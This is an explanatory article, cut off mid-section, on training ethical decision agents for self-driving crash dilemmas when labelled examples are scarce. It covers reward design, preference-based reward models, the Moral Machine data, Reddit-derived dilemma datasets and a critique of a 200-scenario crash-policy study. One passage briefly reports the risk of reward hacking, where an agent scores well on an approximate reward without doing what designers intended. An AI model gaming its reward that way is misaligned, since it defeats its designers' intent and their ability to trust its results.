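# Training moral agents when labelled ethical dilemmas are scarce: synthetic and text-based data, and what carries over to driving

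## What an agent learns from a labelled dilemma

Machine ethics studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. Much recent work in the field trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, on examples of hard choices. The hardest are moral dilemmas, in which every available action breaks a duty or harms someone. A dilemma can be used for training once someone labels it with the action they judge right. Self-driving cars are the usual example, because a car may one day have to choose between two collisions.

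Such labels are scarce because dilemmas are slow to write and people dispute the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that one component of OpenAI's language model InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts, and that Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about a million comparisons, whereas *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 200 crash scenarios for training and testing combined.

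Programming moral rules directly would avoid the need for examples, but *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives several reasons why this works badly: nobody can foresee every situation, "harm" means different things in different settings, and rules contradict one another. A dilemma is the worst case for a strict filter because the rule "harm nobody" removes every option. A trained agent still ranks the options, though how well it ranks them depends on the examples and how the training uses them.

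### One crash, written as data

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards two people on the road, and braking alone can no longer prevent a collision. One person stands to the left, and three are waiting at a bus stop to the right.

Like most crash dilemmas, this invented case derives from the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where there is one. Most people accept steering toward the one man, but most reject a later variant in which a bystander must push a man off a bridge to stop the tram. Both choices kill one person to save five, so people must be judging more than the number of deaths. The Moral Machine, an online platform that collects public verdicts on crashes, uses the trolley problem's layout.

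To train an agent on a crash, researchers first have to describe the crash in a fixed format. Mbrice and colleagues use a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passenger count, its lane position, the relative speed of obstacles and the number of pedestrians in the path of each action. In the invented crash, the pedestrian entries would be 2 ahead, 1 left and 3 right. The available actions are to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right, and the label is one of these. For a language model, the same crash would be a paragraph of text, and the actions would be a list of sentences to choose from. In either format, the agent cannot learn from details the description omits, so if age isn't recorded, it cannot learn to treat a child differently from an adult.

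Which action should be labelled right depends on the normative framework, the general theory of what makes actions right. Under utilitarianism, this depends on the good or harm an action causes, which here favours swerving left. Under deontology, it depends on duties and prohibitions, such as the prohibition on using a person as a mere means. Under virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do, and the pedestrian counts alone don't determine what that is.

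Mbrice and colleagues turn Kantian deontology into a duty to maintain course in every scenario. This is a blunt reading, since a deontologist who accepts the doctrine of double effect could permit the swerve because the driver foresees the one death without intending it. Virtue ethics is even harder to turn into a rule. In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) list about a dozen papers each under deontology and consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism), but only four under virtue ethics. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of codifying virtue ethics.

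### Three ways to train on the label

The most direct way to use a label is to train the agent to imitate it. A neural network takes the 40 numbers and returns a probability for each action, say 0.5 for maintaining course, 0.3 for swerving left and 0.2 for swerving right. If the label is "swerve left", training adjusts the network to raise the 0.3. Repeating this over the whole dataset produces a policy, the learned rule that maps a situation to an action. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes networks that learn ordinary driving in the same way, by reducing the difference between their own behaviour and a human driver's.

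Imitation doesn't take into account how bad a wrong choice is. The label only marks left as correct, so a network that gives a certain probability to hitting three people gets the same penalty as one that gives that probability to hitting two.

Turning the label into a reward can fix this. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that represents how good the result was. Over many trials, training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher rewards. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

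In the crash, the state is the list of 40 numbers. The reward could simply be 1 for the labelled action and 0 for the others, or it could grade all three. Mbrice and colleagues write down a graded formula for each framework: the utilitarian reward falls in proportion to the number of pedestrians hit, and the Kantian reward is −100 for swerving into anyone and 0 otherwise. Applied to the invented crash, with one point per person, the formulas give these values:

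| Action | People hit | Utilitarian reward | Kantian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain course | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Swerve left | 1 | −1 | −100 |
| Swerve right | 3 | −3 | −100 |

Someone has to choose the size of the rewards and penalties. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite driving papers whose collision penalties range from −10 to −1000. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write an effective reward function for a four-by-four grid.

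For the single choice in the table, scale doesn't affect which action is best, since multiplying the utilitarian column by 100 leaves the order unchanged. Scale matters when the reward also covers something else. With −10 for a collision and −1 for each second of delay, an agent loses less reward by causing a collision than by waiting eleven seconds. Even so, most researchers put the ethics in the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy.

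Reward models do away with most of the hand-set numbers. A judge looks at two options for the same crash, say swerving left and maintaining course, and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, takes a state and an action and returns a score, and training adjusts it until the options that judges preferred tend to score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

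P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. Suppose the reward model scores "swerve left" at 2.0 and "maintain course" at 0.5. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the swerve is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's choice. If the judge picked the swerve, the loss is 0.20 and the update is small. If the judge picked the straight course, the loss is 1.70, and the update narrows the gap between the scores. When seven judges out of ten prefer the swerve, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, so disagreement among judges results in a small gap between the scores.

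The predicted probability that one option is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and equal scores always give one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the loss ranks options without establishing whether either is good. This omits information that matters in dilemmas, since a judge who finds both options abhorrent can produce the same label as one who finds both acceptable.

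Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning uses its scores to train the policy. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mbrice and colleagues prefer it in principle because a rule such as "minimise casualties" is easy to write but misses how people weigh considerations in context and the duties they assume without stating. Tennant and colleagues warn that RLHF makes the choice of who supplies the rankings crucial. They add that an agent may find ways to score well on an approximate reward without behaving as its designers intended, which is called reward hacking.

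### One choice or a sequence of choices

The invented crash is a one-step problem, known as a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees the state, acts, and collects its reward, and then the episode ends. A language model that answers a written dilemma usually faces the same kind of problem. In Lambert's account, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

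Driving is a sequence of decisions, and each choice of speed changes the situations that follow. Two seconds before a crash, the car could have slowed down. RL accounts for this by adding up rewards over time, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Rigley and colleagues multiply a reward t steps ahead by the discount factor raised to the power t − 1. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and a collision worth −100 is three seconds away. With a factor of 0.99, the collision counts for about −75 in the present decision. With 0.9, it counts for about −5, and the agent has little reason to brake. A one-step dataset cannot teach the agent to slow down early, because each scenario begins after the chance to do so has passed.

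The update works in much the same way in both settings. The algorithm samples an action and calculates its advantage, which is the reward minus the predicted reward. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, limits the size of each change. With the parameter values that Mbrice and colleagues use, PPO gives no further push to an action with a positive advantage once it has become 20 per cent more likely than before the update.

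Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The average serves as the estimate of expected reward, so GRPO doesn't need a separate network to estimate it.

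### Situations unlike the training data

A policy can do well on its whole training set and still fail on a new case. Tennant and colleagues see an advantage in neural networks because, unlike a simple lookup table, they can return a value for a state that was not in their training data. But a network returns an answer for any list of 40 numbers, and its answer to an unfamiliar list may look as confident as its other answers.

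Suppose the smallest group stands on the left in every training scenario. The policy "always swerve left" then scores perfectly. Testing it on scenarios kept back from training will not expose the flaw if they come from the same source. But if the smallest group is on the right, the car will still swerve left and hit a larger group.

Collecting more data helps only up to a point. Kapse calls it nearly impossible to cover every driving scenario when training by imitation. Errors also compound over a sequence of choices, since a small steering error can take the car to a position missing from the human recordings, where its next choice is even less reliable. RL needs no human recordings, but it needs a lot of trial and error, so developers train in simulation. Tennant and colleagues caution that if the simulator misrepresents the real setting, the agent may learn behaviour that nobody wants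 outside the simulator.

### Where a moral judgement could enter a car

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving systems as a chain of modules. In Kapse's description, sensors such as cameras and radar feed a perception module, which identifies objects and lanes. A prediction module then predicts what other road users will do, a planning module selects a safe path, and a control module follows it using the steering, throttle and brakes. In the invented crash, the perception module would detect two people ahead, the prediction module would estimate whether they will step aside, the planning module would compare the three paths, and the control module would turn the wheel or leave it alone.

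Moral judgement belongs naturally in planning, where the system compares alternatives. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) pointed out that an automated car can predict several crash paths and select the one with the lowest damage or likelihood of collision. Goodall concluded that some of these decisions have a moral component and that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. Mbrice and colleagues propose a separate component that overrides the ordinary driving system only when braking cannot prevent a collision. The ordinary system still makes everyday decisions, such as how much room to give a cyclist.

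A judgement made in planning is limited by the information that earlier modules pass on. Kapse observes that object detectors typically output a box and a class name and discard the rest of the scene. A rule that protects children can't work if the detector labels a child only as "pedestrian". Detection errors also affect planning. If two people are ahead and one is to the left, but perception misses one of the two ahead, a utilitarian planner counts one person in each direction and has no reason to swerve.

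End-to-end systems replace the chain with a network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Many newer designs combine features of both. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes systems in which perception, prediction and planning remain recognisable parts but are trained together under one objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, argues that such systems count as end-to-end because their training focuses on the final driving behaviour, whatever structure they retain.

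In a jointly trained system, developers can introduce a moral judgement through the choice of training examples or by adding a term to the objective, to be balanced against the terms for reaching the destination and avoiding collisions. Either way, the judgement affects the whole network, so if the car swerves the wrong way, engineers may struggle to tell whether the system miscounted the people or chose the wrong response.

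## Collecting and labelling dilemmas with people

A car with cameras can record driving all day without capturing a moral dilemma. Crashes are rare, and few give the driver a real choice between two harms. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, consider the frequency of such cases extremely hard to estimate. Drivers who die in a crash cannot report a dilemma, and those who survive may not have noticed one.

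Even a well-documented crash makes a poor training example. The record covers the path the car took and the injuries that followed, but nobody knows for certain what would have happened on the other paths, so anyone labelling the case has to reconstruct the driver's options first. A learning system would also need many such crashes. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that events that are both rare and serious are hard for methods that learn from large numbers of examples.

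Researchers write most dilemmas themselves, which is slow. They have to invent a situation, state the options, rule out any easy solution and check that readers understand the case as intended. A codebook (written rules for constructing and labelling scenarios) keeps several writers consistent, but it also fixes in advance which details can vary. Text games take similar work because people have to annotate the scenes by hand.

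### How the possible cases multiply

Writing dilemmas is slow, and a few hundred would cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. The Moral Machine, for example, draws its victims from 20 character types, such as a man, a girl, a female doctor and a dog. Types can repeat and order doesn't matter, so there are C(19 + k, k) different groups of k characters. This gives 20 groups of one, 210 of two, 1,540 of three and 8,855 of four. Including the empty group, there are 10,626 groups of up to four characters, which form about 56 million pairs.

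The platform allows groups of up to five, which raises the number of pairs to about 1.4 billion. Each pair comes in 18 versions. Either group can be the one in the car's path. Both groups can be pedestrians, or one can be the car's passengers. The crossing can have no signal, or a signal that makes it legal or illegal to cross. This gives about 25 billion dilemmas, without varying the speed, the weather or the chance that a person survives.

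Nobody can label 25 billion cases, so researchers have to assume that what people think about one case carries over to similar ones. The assumption can fail when features interact, that is, when the weight of one feature depends on another. For example, people might blame an adult for crossing on a red light but not a child. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) calculate that even a simple description of the Moral Machine's cases has more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions. Researchers can't tell from a small dataset which of them matter.

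### What the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions contain

The Moral Machine seems to contradict the claim that labelled dilemmas are scarce. Awad and colleagues used it to gather 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In each session, a visitor judges 13 crashes in which a self-driving car has lost its brakes, clicking on one of two outcomes for each. Twelve of the crashes test six contrasts, with two crashes per contrast: men against women, young against old, fit against less fit, high against low social status, humans against pets, and more people against fewer. In these twelve, the program randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth crash is entirely random.

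The documentation for *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which uses the same format, explains one record. The car carries a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. The pedestrians, who are crossing legally, are the same four characters plus a male athlete. If the car stays on course, it hits a barrier and the passengers die, and if it swerves, the pedestrians die. The respondent chose to swerve. In crashes that test numbers, the larger group always contains the smaller one plus at least one more character, so these records never pit one child against three adults.

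Awad and colleagues put the number of possible non-random dilemmas at about 26 million. Forty million decisions therefore amount to roughly one and a half answers per dilemma, too few to show how opinion divides on any particular case. The study instead estimates, for each contrast, how much more likely respondents were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaged across all the other details. The difference for age is 0.49 in favour of the young. Since respondents had to spare one group or the other, they spared the younger group in about three choices out of four.

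By contrast, the project's Moral Machine Classic dataset has three trolley problems with an average of 17,720 answers each, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers. The dataset shows very precisely how people split on those problems, but a model trained on it would have only three situations to learn from.

The main dataset has far more combinations, but they vary within a narrow template. The car always has two options with certain outcomes, and it always identifies the characters correctly. The respondent is never related to them. Awad and colleagues call the certainty technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project tractable. In a later article, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain that they deliberately left out the option to slow down and stop safely, because respondents could have used it to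 avoid the hard choice. An agent trained on these records would never see a case in which braking was right, or a choice between a high chance of bruising one person and a small chance of killing two.

Converting the crashes into numbers makes the narrowness easy to see. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) represents each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers: four for the structure of the scene, two for the size of the groups and 20 for the character types. The researchers subtract one outcome's values from the other's, so characters who appear on both sides cancel out. This reduces the choice between four and five victims described above to one male athlete and the details of the road. It also makes a choice between one man and two men look the same as a choice between four men and five. More clicks would make the estimated weight of each number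 more precise, but they would add no information about speed, visibility or injury, which the list omits.

The respondents were also self-selected, and most found the site because it went viral. Only 492,921 players completed the optional survey about age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not match any country's population, though they think it resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to use driverless cars first. They are somewhat reassured that people in culturally similar countries gave similar answers.

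Averaging across countries hides some differences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in the Western cluster, and much stronger in a cluster dominated by Latin America. Among those surveyed, personal characteristics changed the strength of preferences only slightly and never reversed one, which is some evidence that the strongest preferences are widely shared, at least among people who chose to play.

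### The dispute over using the answers for policy

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published rules for dilemmas. One gives human life priority over animal life, as most respondents would. Another prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, whereas respondents strongly favoured sparing the young.

Critics of crowdsourcing object that laypeople may be biased or ill-informed, so experts should settle ethical trade-offs. Awad and colleagues (2020) agree that experts should decide, and they reject referendums. They argue that experts still need to know what the public thinks, either to break ties or to prepare for anger when a rule departs from public opinion. This modest defence works for the German case, where the commission can keep its rule on age while knowing that it will face a backlash the first time a car kills a child to spare an older person.

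A second criticism is that real crashes offer more than two actions and have uncertain results. Defenders of simple scenarios reply that they let researchers isolate one factor at a time, while findings from a realistic crash would apply only to that crash. This is a good reason to use simple scenarios in a psychology experiment but a weaker reason to train a car on them, because the car will meet the complications that the experiment removed.

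The critics also consider the scenarios too improbable to deserve attention. Awad and colleagues answer that a single such crash could badly damage public trust, and that ordinary driving involves the same trade-offs between small risks. A car that moves away from a truck and closer to a cyclist shifts risk onto the cyclist. Over millions of miles, such choices affect who dies. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One driving program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, but the second saves only one cyclist. They concede that data from all-or-nothing crashes do not solve the problem of how to distribute risk and are only a starting point for studying it.

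It also states in a footnote that the answers are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of automated vehicles. Yet three of its authors helped to write *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which used the answers for something close to that. The paper used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to fit a model of each person's preferences. When a new dilemma arises, the system works out which option would win a vote among the models.

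That is an average of 14 answers per person, from which the system estimates weights for 23 features, so each individual model is based on little data. The researchers also could not test the models' collective choice on the real data, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million people would have chosen in a given dilemma. LaCroix objects that the project turns a description of what people prefer into a claim about what a car should do. The voting system is hard to reconcile with the 2020 footnote unless the system is only a demonstration and other considerations would be added before anyone put it in a car.

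### Dilemmas from online forums

Researchers can collect dilemmas that people describe from their own lives instead of writing new ones. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where users recount a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They wanted cases closer to the questions people actually ask than the stylised or synthetic dilemmas in datasets such as MoralChoice (Scherrer and colleagues, 2023).

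The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 comments. Because language models train on Reddit, a model might repeat a memorised verdict on a post without weighing the case. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a language model rewrite every post in neutral wording. They then asked the model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only those it never identified as forum posts. Only 7.2 per cent passed, so this one precaution reduced the dataset to 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 each.

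The commenters judged the original posts, but models are trained on rewritten versions, which may lack details that influenced the verdicts. Of the forum's five standard verdicts, the researchers kept only the two that blame or clear the person asking. They dropped "everyone is at fault", "nobody is at fault" and "not enough information". The first two are arguably the natural verdicts on a real dilemma, in which every option wrongs someone or no option deserves blame.

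In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025) kept many more cases by having a language model do most of the labelling. They took 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums, covering legal and professional questions as well as private life. The model extracted 13 features from each post, including the action, the people affected, the severity and duration of the consequences, the person's intention and the principles upheld or violated. The last feature is the label, which is morally right, morally wrong or morally grey.

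Eight ethicists checked the model's work on 32 cases and broadly agreed with it. Aijaz and colleagues admit that this sample, about one case in 420, may be too small to support conclusions about the whole dataset. They also compared the labels with the top comments on 1,000 posts and report close alignment. The model may have seen those posts and comments in training, which weakens this second check. Russo and colleagues filtered out most of their data to avoid this problem.

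A study by Russo and colleagues gives a more direct reason to doubt machine labels for hard cases. They asked ten language models to judge their dilemmas repeatedly and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The models matched people well where people agreed, but where human opinion was almost evenly split, the GPT models' shares differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often gave one dominant answer in these cases, usually "acceptable". A model that labels 13,576 ambiguous posts may therefore make many of them look more settled than they are.

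### Collecting judgements about driving

Neither forum dataset focuses on driving. In *TrolleyMod v1.0*, Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018) tried to collect driving choices in a setting more realistic than the Moral Machine's drawings. They modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so that a person sits in the driver's seat of a car that accelerates by itself towards people or objects on either side of the road. The person can only swerve left or right, and the designer can add invisible barriers to make sure the car hits something. The program records the collision and details such as the victims' ages, sexes and group size, then starts the next scenario.

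The paper presents the platform and reports no data from participants. Its method would add time pressure and a view of the road, but participants would still have only the Moral Machine's two options and could not brake. A designer also has to arrange the scenarios on the map. A swerve made in a second may be a reflex rather than a judgement. Awad and colleagues (2020) argue that cars should follow what people think best when they can reflect calmly, because engineers can program a car in advance and needn't copy a panicking driver. Whether survey answers match behaviour at the wheel is a separate empirical question.

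Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, at North Carolina State University, reject the trolley problem. As NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the 'Trolley Problem'* explains, they study everyday choices, such as speeding or running a red light, that can lead to life-or-death situations. They use the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which holds that people judge an act by the person's character or intention, the act itself and its outcome.

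The team wrote seven traffic scenarios and programmed them into virtual reality. In each scenario, the agent, the deed and the consequence have two settings each, which gives eight versions per scenario and 56 in all. In one version of the school-run scenario, a caring parent brakes at a yellow light and the child arrives on time, while in another, an abusive parent runs a red light and causes an accident. Each participant sees one version of every scenario and rates the driver's behaviour from one to ten.

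Few of these scenarios are dilemmas in the strict sense, because stopping at the light is usually a blameless option. They could still help to train a car, which will approach yellow lights far more often than it has to choose whom to hit. The ratings need careful handling because participants rate the whole story, including how it ended, while a car has to act before it knows the outcome. If people are more forgiving of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone, a car trained directly on their ratings could learn that running red lights is sometimes fine. It's also unclear what should replace the caring or abusive parent when software is driving.

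In 2025 members of the same group tested the method on 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy. They measured which ethical framework each participant favoured, expecting utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists to judge the scenarios differently. According to AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, all three groups reached the same conclusions. Dubljević thinks this means the findings generalise, though the team plans to test broader populations and other languages. The result suggests that everyday driving may be easier to handle than unavoidable crashes, but it offers little guidance on those crashes, where utilitarianism and deontology can recommend different actions.

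| Dataset | Cases | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | About 26 million possible, plus random ones | Program that combines 20 character types | One choice between two outcomes; about 1.5 answers per possible case |
| Moral Machine Classic | 3 | Trolley problems | One choice between two outcomes; about 17,720 answers per case |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 1,618 | Rewritten Reddit posts | Share of people who find the act acceptable; about 32 answers per case |
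| Moral Compass | 13,576 | Posts from 28 Reddit forums | Right, wrong or grey, assigned by a language model |
| Realistic traffic scenarios | 56 (7 in 8 versions) | Written by researchers | Rating from 1 to 10 |

### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same cases, researchers usually report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two raters label 100 crashes "maintain course", "swerve left" or "swerve right", and they give the same label to 70 of them. Each rater uses the three labels for 30, 50 and 20 per cent of the cases. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, the probability of agreement would have been

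0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both raters had given the three labels to 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the cases, chance agreement would have been 66 per cent, and the same 70 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of only about 0.12.

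Kappa measures how consistently raters agree, not whether their labels are correct. A codebook that told raters always to hit the smaller group would bring kappa close to 1, but the labels would reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the codebook. A low kappa can mean that raters misread the scenarios, or that they understood them and disagreed about what matters. Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps to distinguish these two cases, since someone with a settled view should give the same answer twice.

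### Choosing what to record

Once people disagree, the researcher has to decide what goes into the dataset. The most common shortcut is to ask a few people and keep the majority answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of the population would swerve left and 40 per cent would stay on course, and the researcher asks three people at random. The probability that at least two of them favour the swerve is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

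With three people labelling each dilemma, the label matches the majority view only 64.8 per cent of the time. In the other 35.2 per cent, the dataset records the minority's answer as correct. All three people agree in 28 per cent of samples, which makes the case look uncontroversial. Asking eleven people raises the match rate to only about 75 per cent. A very large sample would identify the majority almost every time, but the label would still not show that two people in five disagreed.

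The alternative is to keep the whole distribution, as Russo and colleagues do. An agent can then train on a target such as "0.6 left, 0.4 straight", and its loss is lowest when it predicts those proportions. This preserves the difference between a split case and a nearly unanimous one, but it needs more answers per case. With 32 independent answers, the standard error for a true 60/40 split is about nine percentage points, so a sample could easily show 50/50 or 70/30. The same number of forum comments is probably less informative, because people can read earlier replies before writing their own.

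An agent also can't act on a distribution of votes directly, because it has to choose one action. If a car always picks the more popular option, the minority never gets its way, however large it is. If it picks at random in proportion to the votes, identical crashes will end differently by chance, which a victim's family would not accept. The data don't contain a rule for turning the distribution into an action, so someone has to choose one.

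Researchers can also record one label per normative framework. The invented crash from the previous section would be labelled "swerve left" for utilitarianism and "maintain course" for Mbrice and colleagues' Kantian rule. Their 200-scenario crash dataset follows this approach, but formulas assign the labels instead of human raters. Labelling by framework removes much of the disagreement within each label, because two people applying the same framework to the same facts will often reach the same answer. People still disagree about which framework the car should follow.

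Aijaz and colleagues make that decision adjustable. Their method scores an action separately for its consequences, the person's intention and the principles at stake, then adds the scores using weights that depend on the field. Suppose a lie told to protect a friend scores +0.6 for consequences, +0.8 for intention and −0.9 for principles. With equal weights, the total is about +0.17, so the lie is rated slightly right. If principles count for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, the total is −0.26 and the lie is rated wrong. The method makes it easy to see why a verdict changed, but the result depends on weights that no rater supplied. Aijaz and colleagues also assign intentions to deontology and principles to virtue ethics, whereas many philosophers would associate deontology with duties and virtue ethics with character.

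### Whether there is a right answer to record

LaCroix argues that researchers cannot use dilemmas to show whether a machine acts ethically, however they label them. He defines a benchmark as a dataset with a measure of how well a model performs a task. A score of 85 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, means that the model named 85 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the meaning of "correct" is clear. With the Moral Machine's data, the score would measure how closely an algorithm's choices match the average respondent's. A perfect score would show that the algorithm predicts public opinion. To conclude that it acts ethically, researchers would also have to assume that the public is right, which no survey can establish.

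The second step concerns the purpose of the trolley problem. Philippa Foot used the runaway tram to think about abortion, because people have fewer settled convictions about trams. Philosophers change one detail of such a case at a time until people's reactions change, and then ask what explains the shift. The conclusion, as LaCroix puts it, is that if your intuitions are like this, then this principle explains them. This procedure doesn't show that any of the options is right. LaCroix therefore considers it a category mistake to use the cases to validate a machine, and adds that dilemmas have no right answer by design.

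That last claim is stronger than the argument requires. A question can be difficult by design and still have an answer, and LaCroix grants in a footnote that dilemmas could validate a system if someone had shown that utilitarianism, for instance, was correct. The argument does establish that nobody has settled which answers are right, so nobody can mark an agent against them.

The best reply to LaCroix appeals to moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts. If that view is true, public acceptance is the closest available measure of ethical behaviour, and the Moral Machine is the right tool. LaCroix accepts this inference but considers it irrelevant to his objection, which is that researchers often present a measure of public opinion as a measure of ethics, and over time the first replaces the second. If a manufacturer called its car ethical because it did well on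 trolley problems, buyers would reasonably take that to mean more than agreement with a survey.

The data still have a legitimate use after this exchange, provided that researchers state what they are measuring. Russo and colleagues do this when they report the distance between a model's verdicts and the public's without claiming that the public is right. Some tests also work without a complete answer key. In the invented crash, swerving towards the three people at the bus stop isn't the best option under either formula, so an agent that chooses it has made a mistake on either view. But the same test can't be used to judge whether an agent should swerve left or stay on course, because the two frameworks disagree about that choice.

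## Training a crash policy on 200 labelled scenarios

Mbrice and colleagues avoid the disagreement between frameworks by scoring an agent against one framework at a time. Their Ethical Decision Head is a small neural network that chooses a path when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They trained it on the preferences of two people and compared its choices with labels derived from written rules. The utilitarian version scored poorly, and they concluded that the two people had taught it to value self-sacrifice above saving the most lives. The study is small enough to check with simple arithmetic, which supports only part of that conclusion.

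### Writing and labelling the scenarios

The team first wrote descriptions of unavoidable collisions, varying the number, type and vulnerability of the people on each path. Two graders then independently used a codebook to find the correct action in each scenario. Whenever they disagreed, the team looked for a gap or ambiguity in the rules and revised the codebook and the scenarios. The team repeated this until the graders were consistent enough, and the graders then graded all 200 scenarios a final time.

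This procedure is good at exposing vague rules. "Hit the fewest people" doesn't settle the choice when one person stands on each side, so two graders will eventually choose differently. But agreement can also rise because the team rewrites the scenarios that divided the graders, and those may be the hardest dilemmas. The team kept no agreement statistics from any round, so readers can't tell how consistent the graders were at the start or the end.

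The utilitarian label is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is "swerve left" in 100 scenarios, "maintain course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40. The Kantian label is "maintain course" in all 200. The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and held back 40 for testing.

The network receives each scenario as a list of 40 numbers. The researchers chose features that the CARLA driving simulator also provides, so they could later connect the network to a simulated car. They did not run the scenarios in CARLA, so they did not test whether a swerve would have worked.

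The network has five outputs, but the researchers lower the scores for braking and accelerating by a billion, so it chooses only between maintaining course, swerving left and swerving right. Training ran for two million decisions, or about 12,500 for each of the 160 training scenarios. With about 44,000 weights, the network could memorise all 160 answers, so only the 40 held-back scenarios can test whether it learned anything more general.

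Mbrice and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human judgement. Codebook labels record what a framework's rule prescribes, and the team used them to score the agent. The graders' answers show whether people can apply the rule consistently, and the team used them to improve the codebook. The raters' preferences are supposed to express moral intuition, and the team used them to train the reward model. The two raters came from a college population and had not studied the two theories. They looked at pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Nobody asked them which action would hit the fewest people, so the team trained the agent on a different question from the one they tested it on.

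### Combining safety rules with preferences

The agent's reward has three parts:

R_total = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

The base term covers hard safety constraints and gives the agent something to learn from before the reward model has seen enough preferences. The learned term is the reward model's score for an action. The researchers fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The explicit term is the utilitarian or Kantian penalty, and λ switches it on (1) or off (0).

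The explicit term is off by default. Without it, the formula rewards saving more pedestrians only if the base term does, and Mbrice and colleagues give no equation for the base term. They also don't explain how the utilitarian run differed from the Kantian one when the explicit term was off.

The weights make preferences a little more than twice as important as safety only if both terms vary by similar amounts. The researchers standardise the learned scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then limit them to between −3 and 3. If a reward model that has learned almost nothing scores three actions at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the standardised scores are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying by the 0.7 weight gives 0.86, 0 and −0.86, the same rewards that scores of 10, 0 and −10 would produce. Standardising over many more scores, as would happen in practice, would still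 enlarge small random differences, so an untrained reward model could influence the policy as much as a well-trained one.

### The scores against simple baselines

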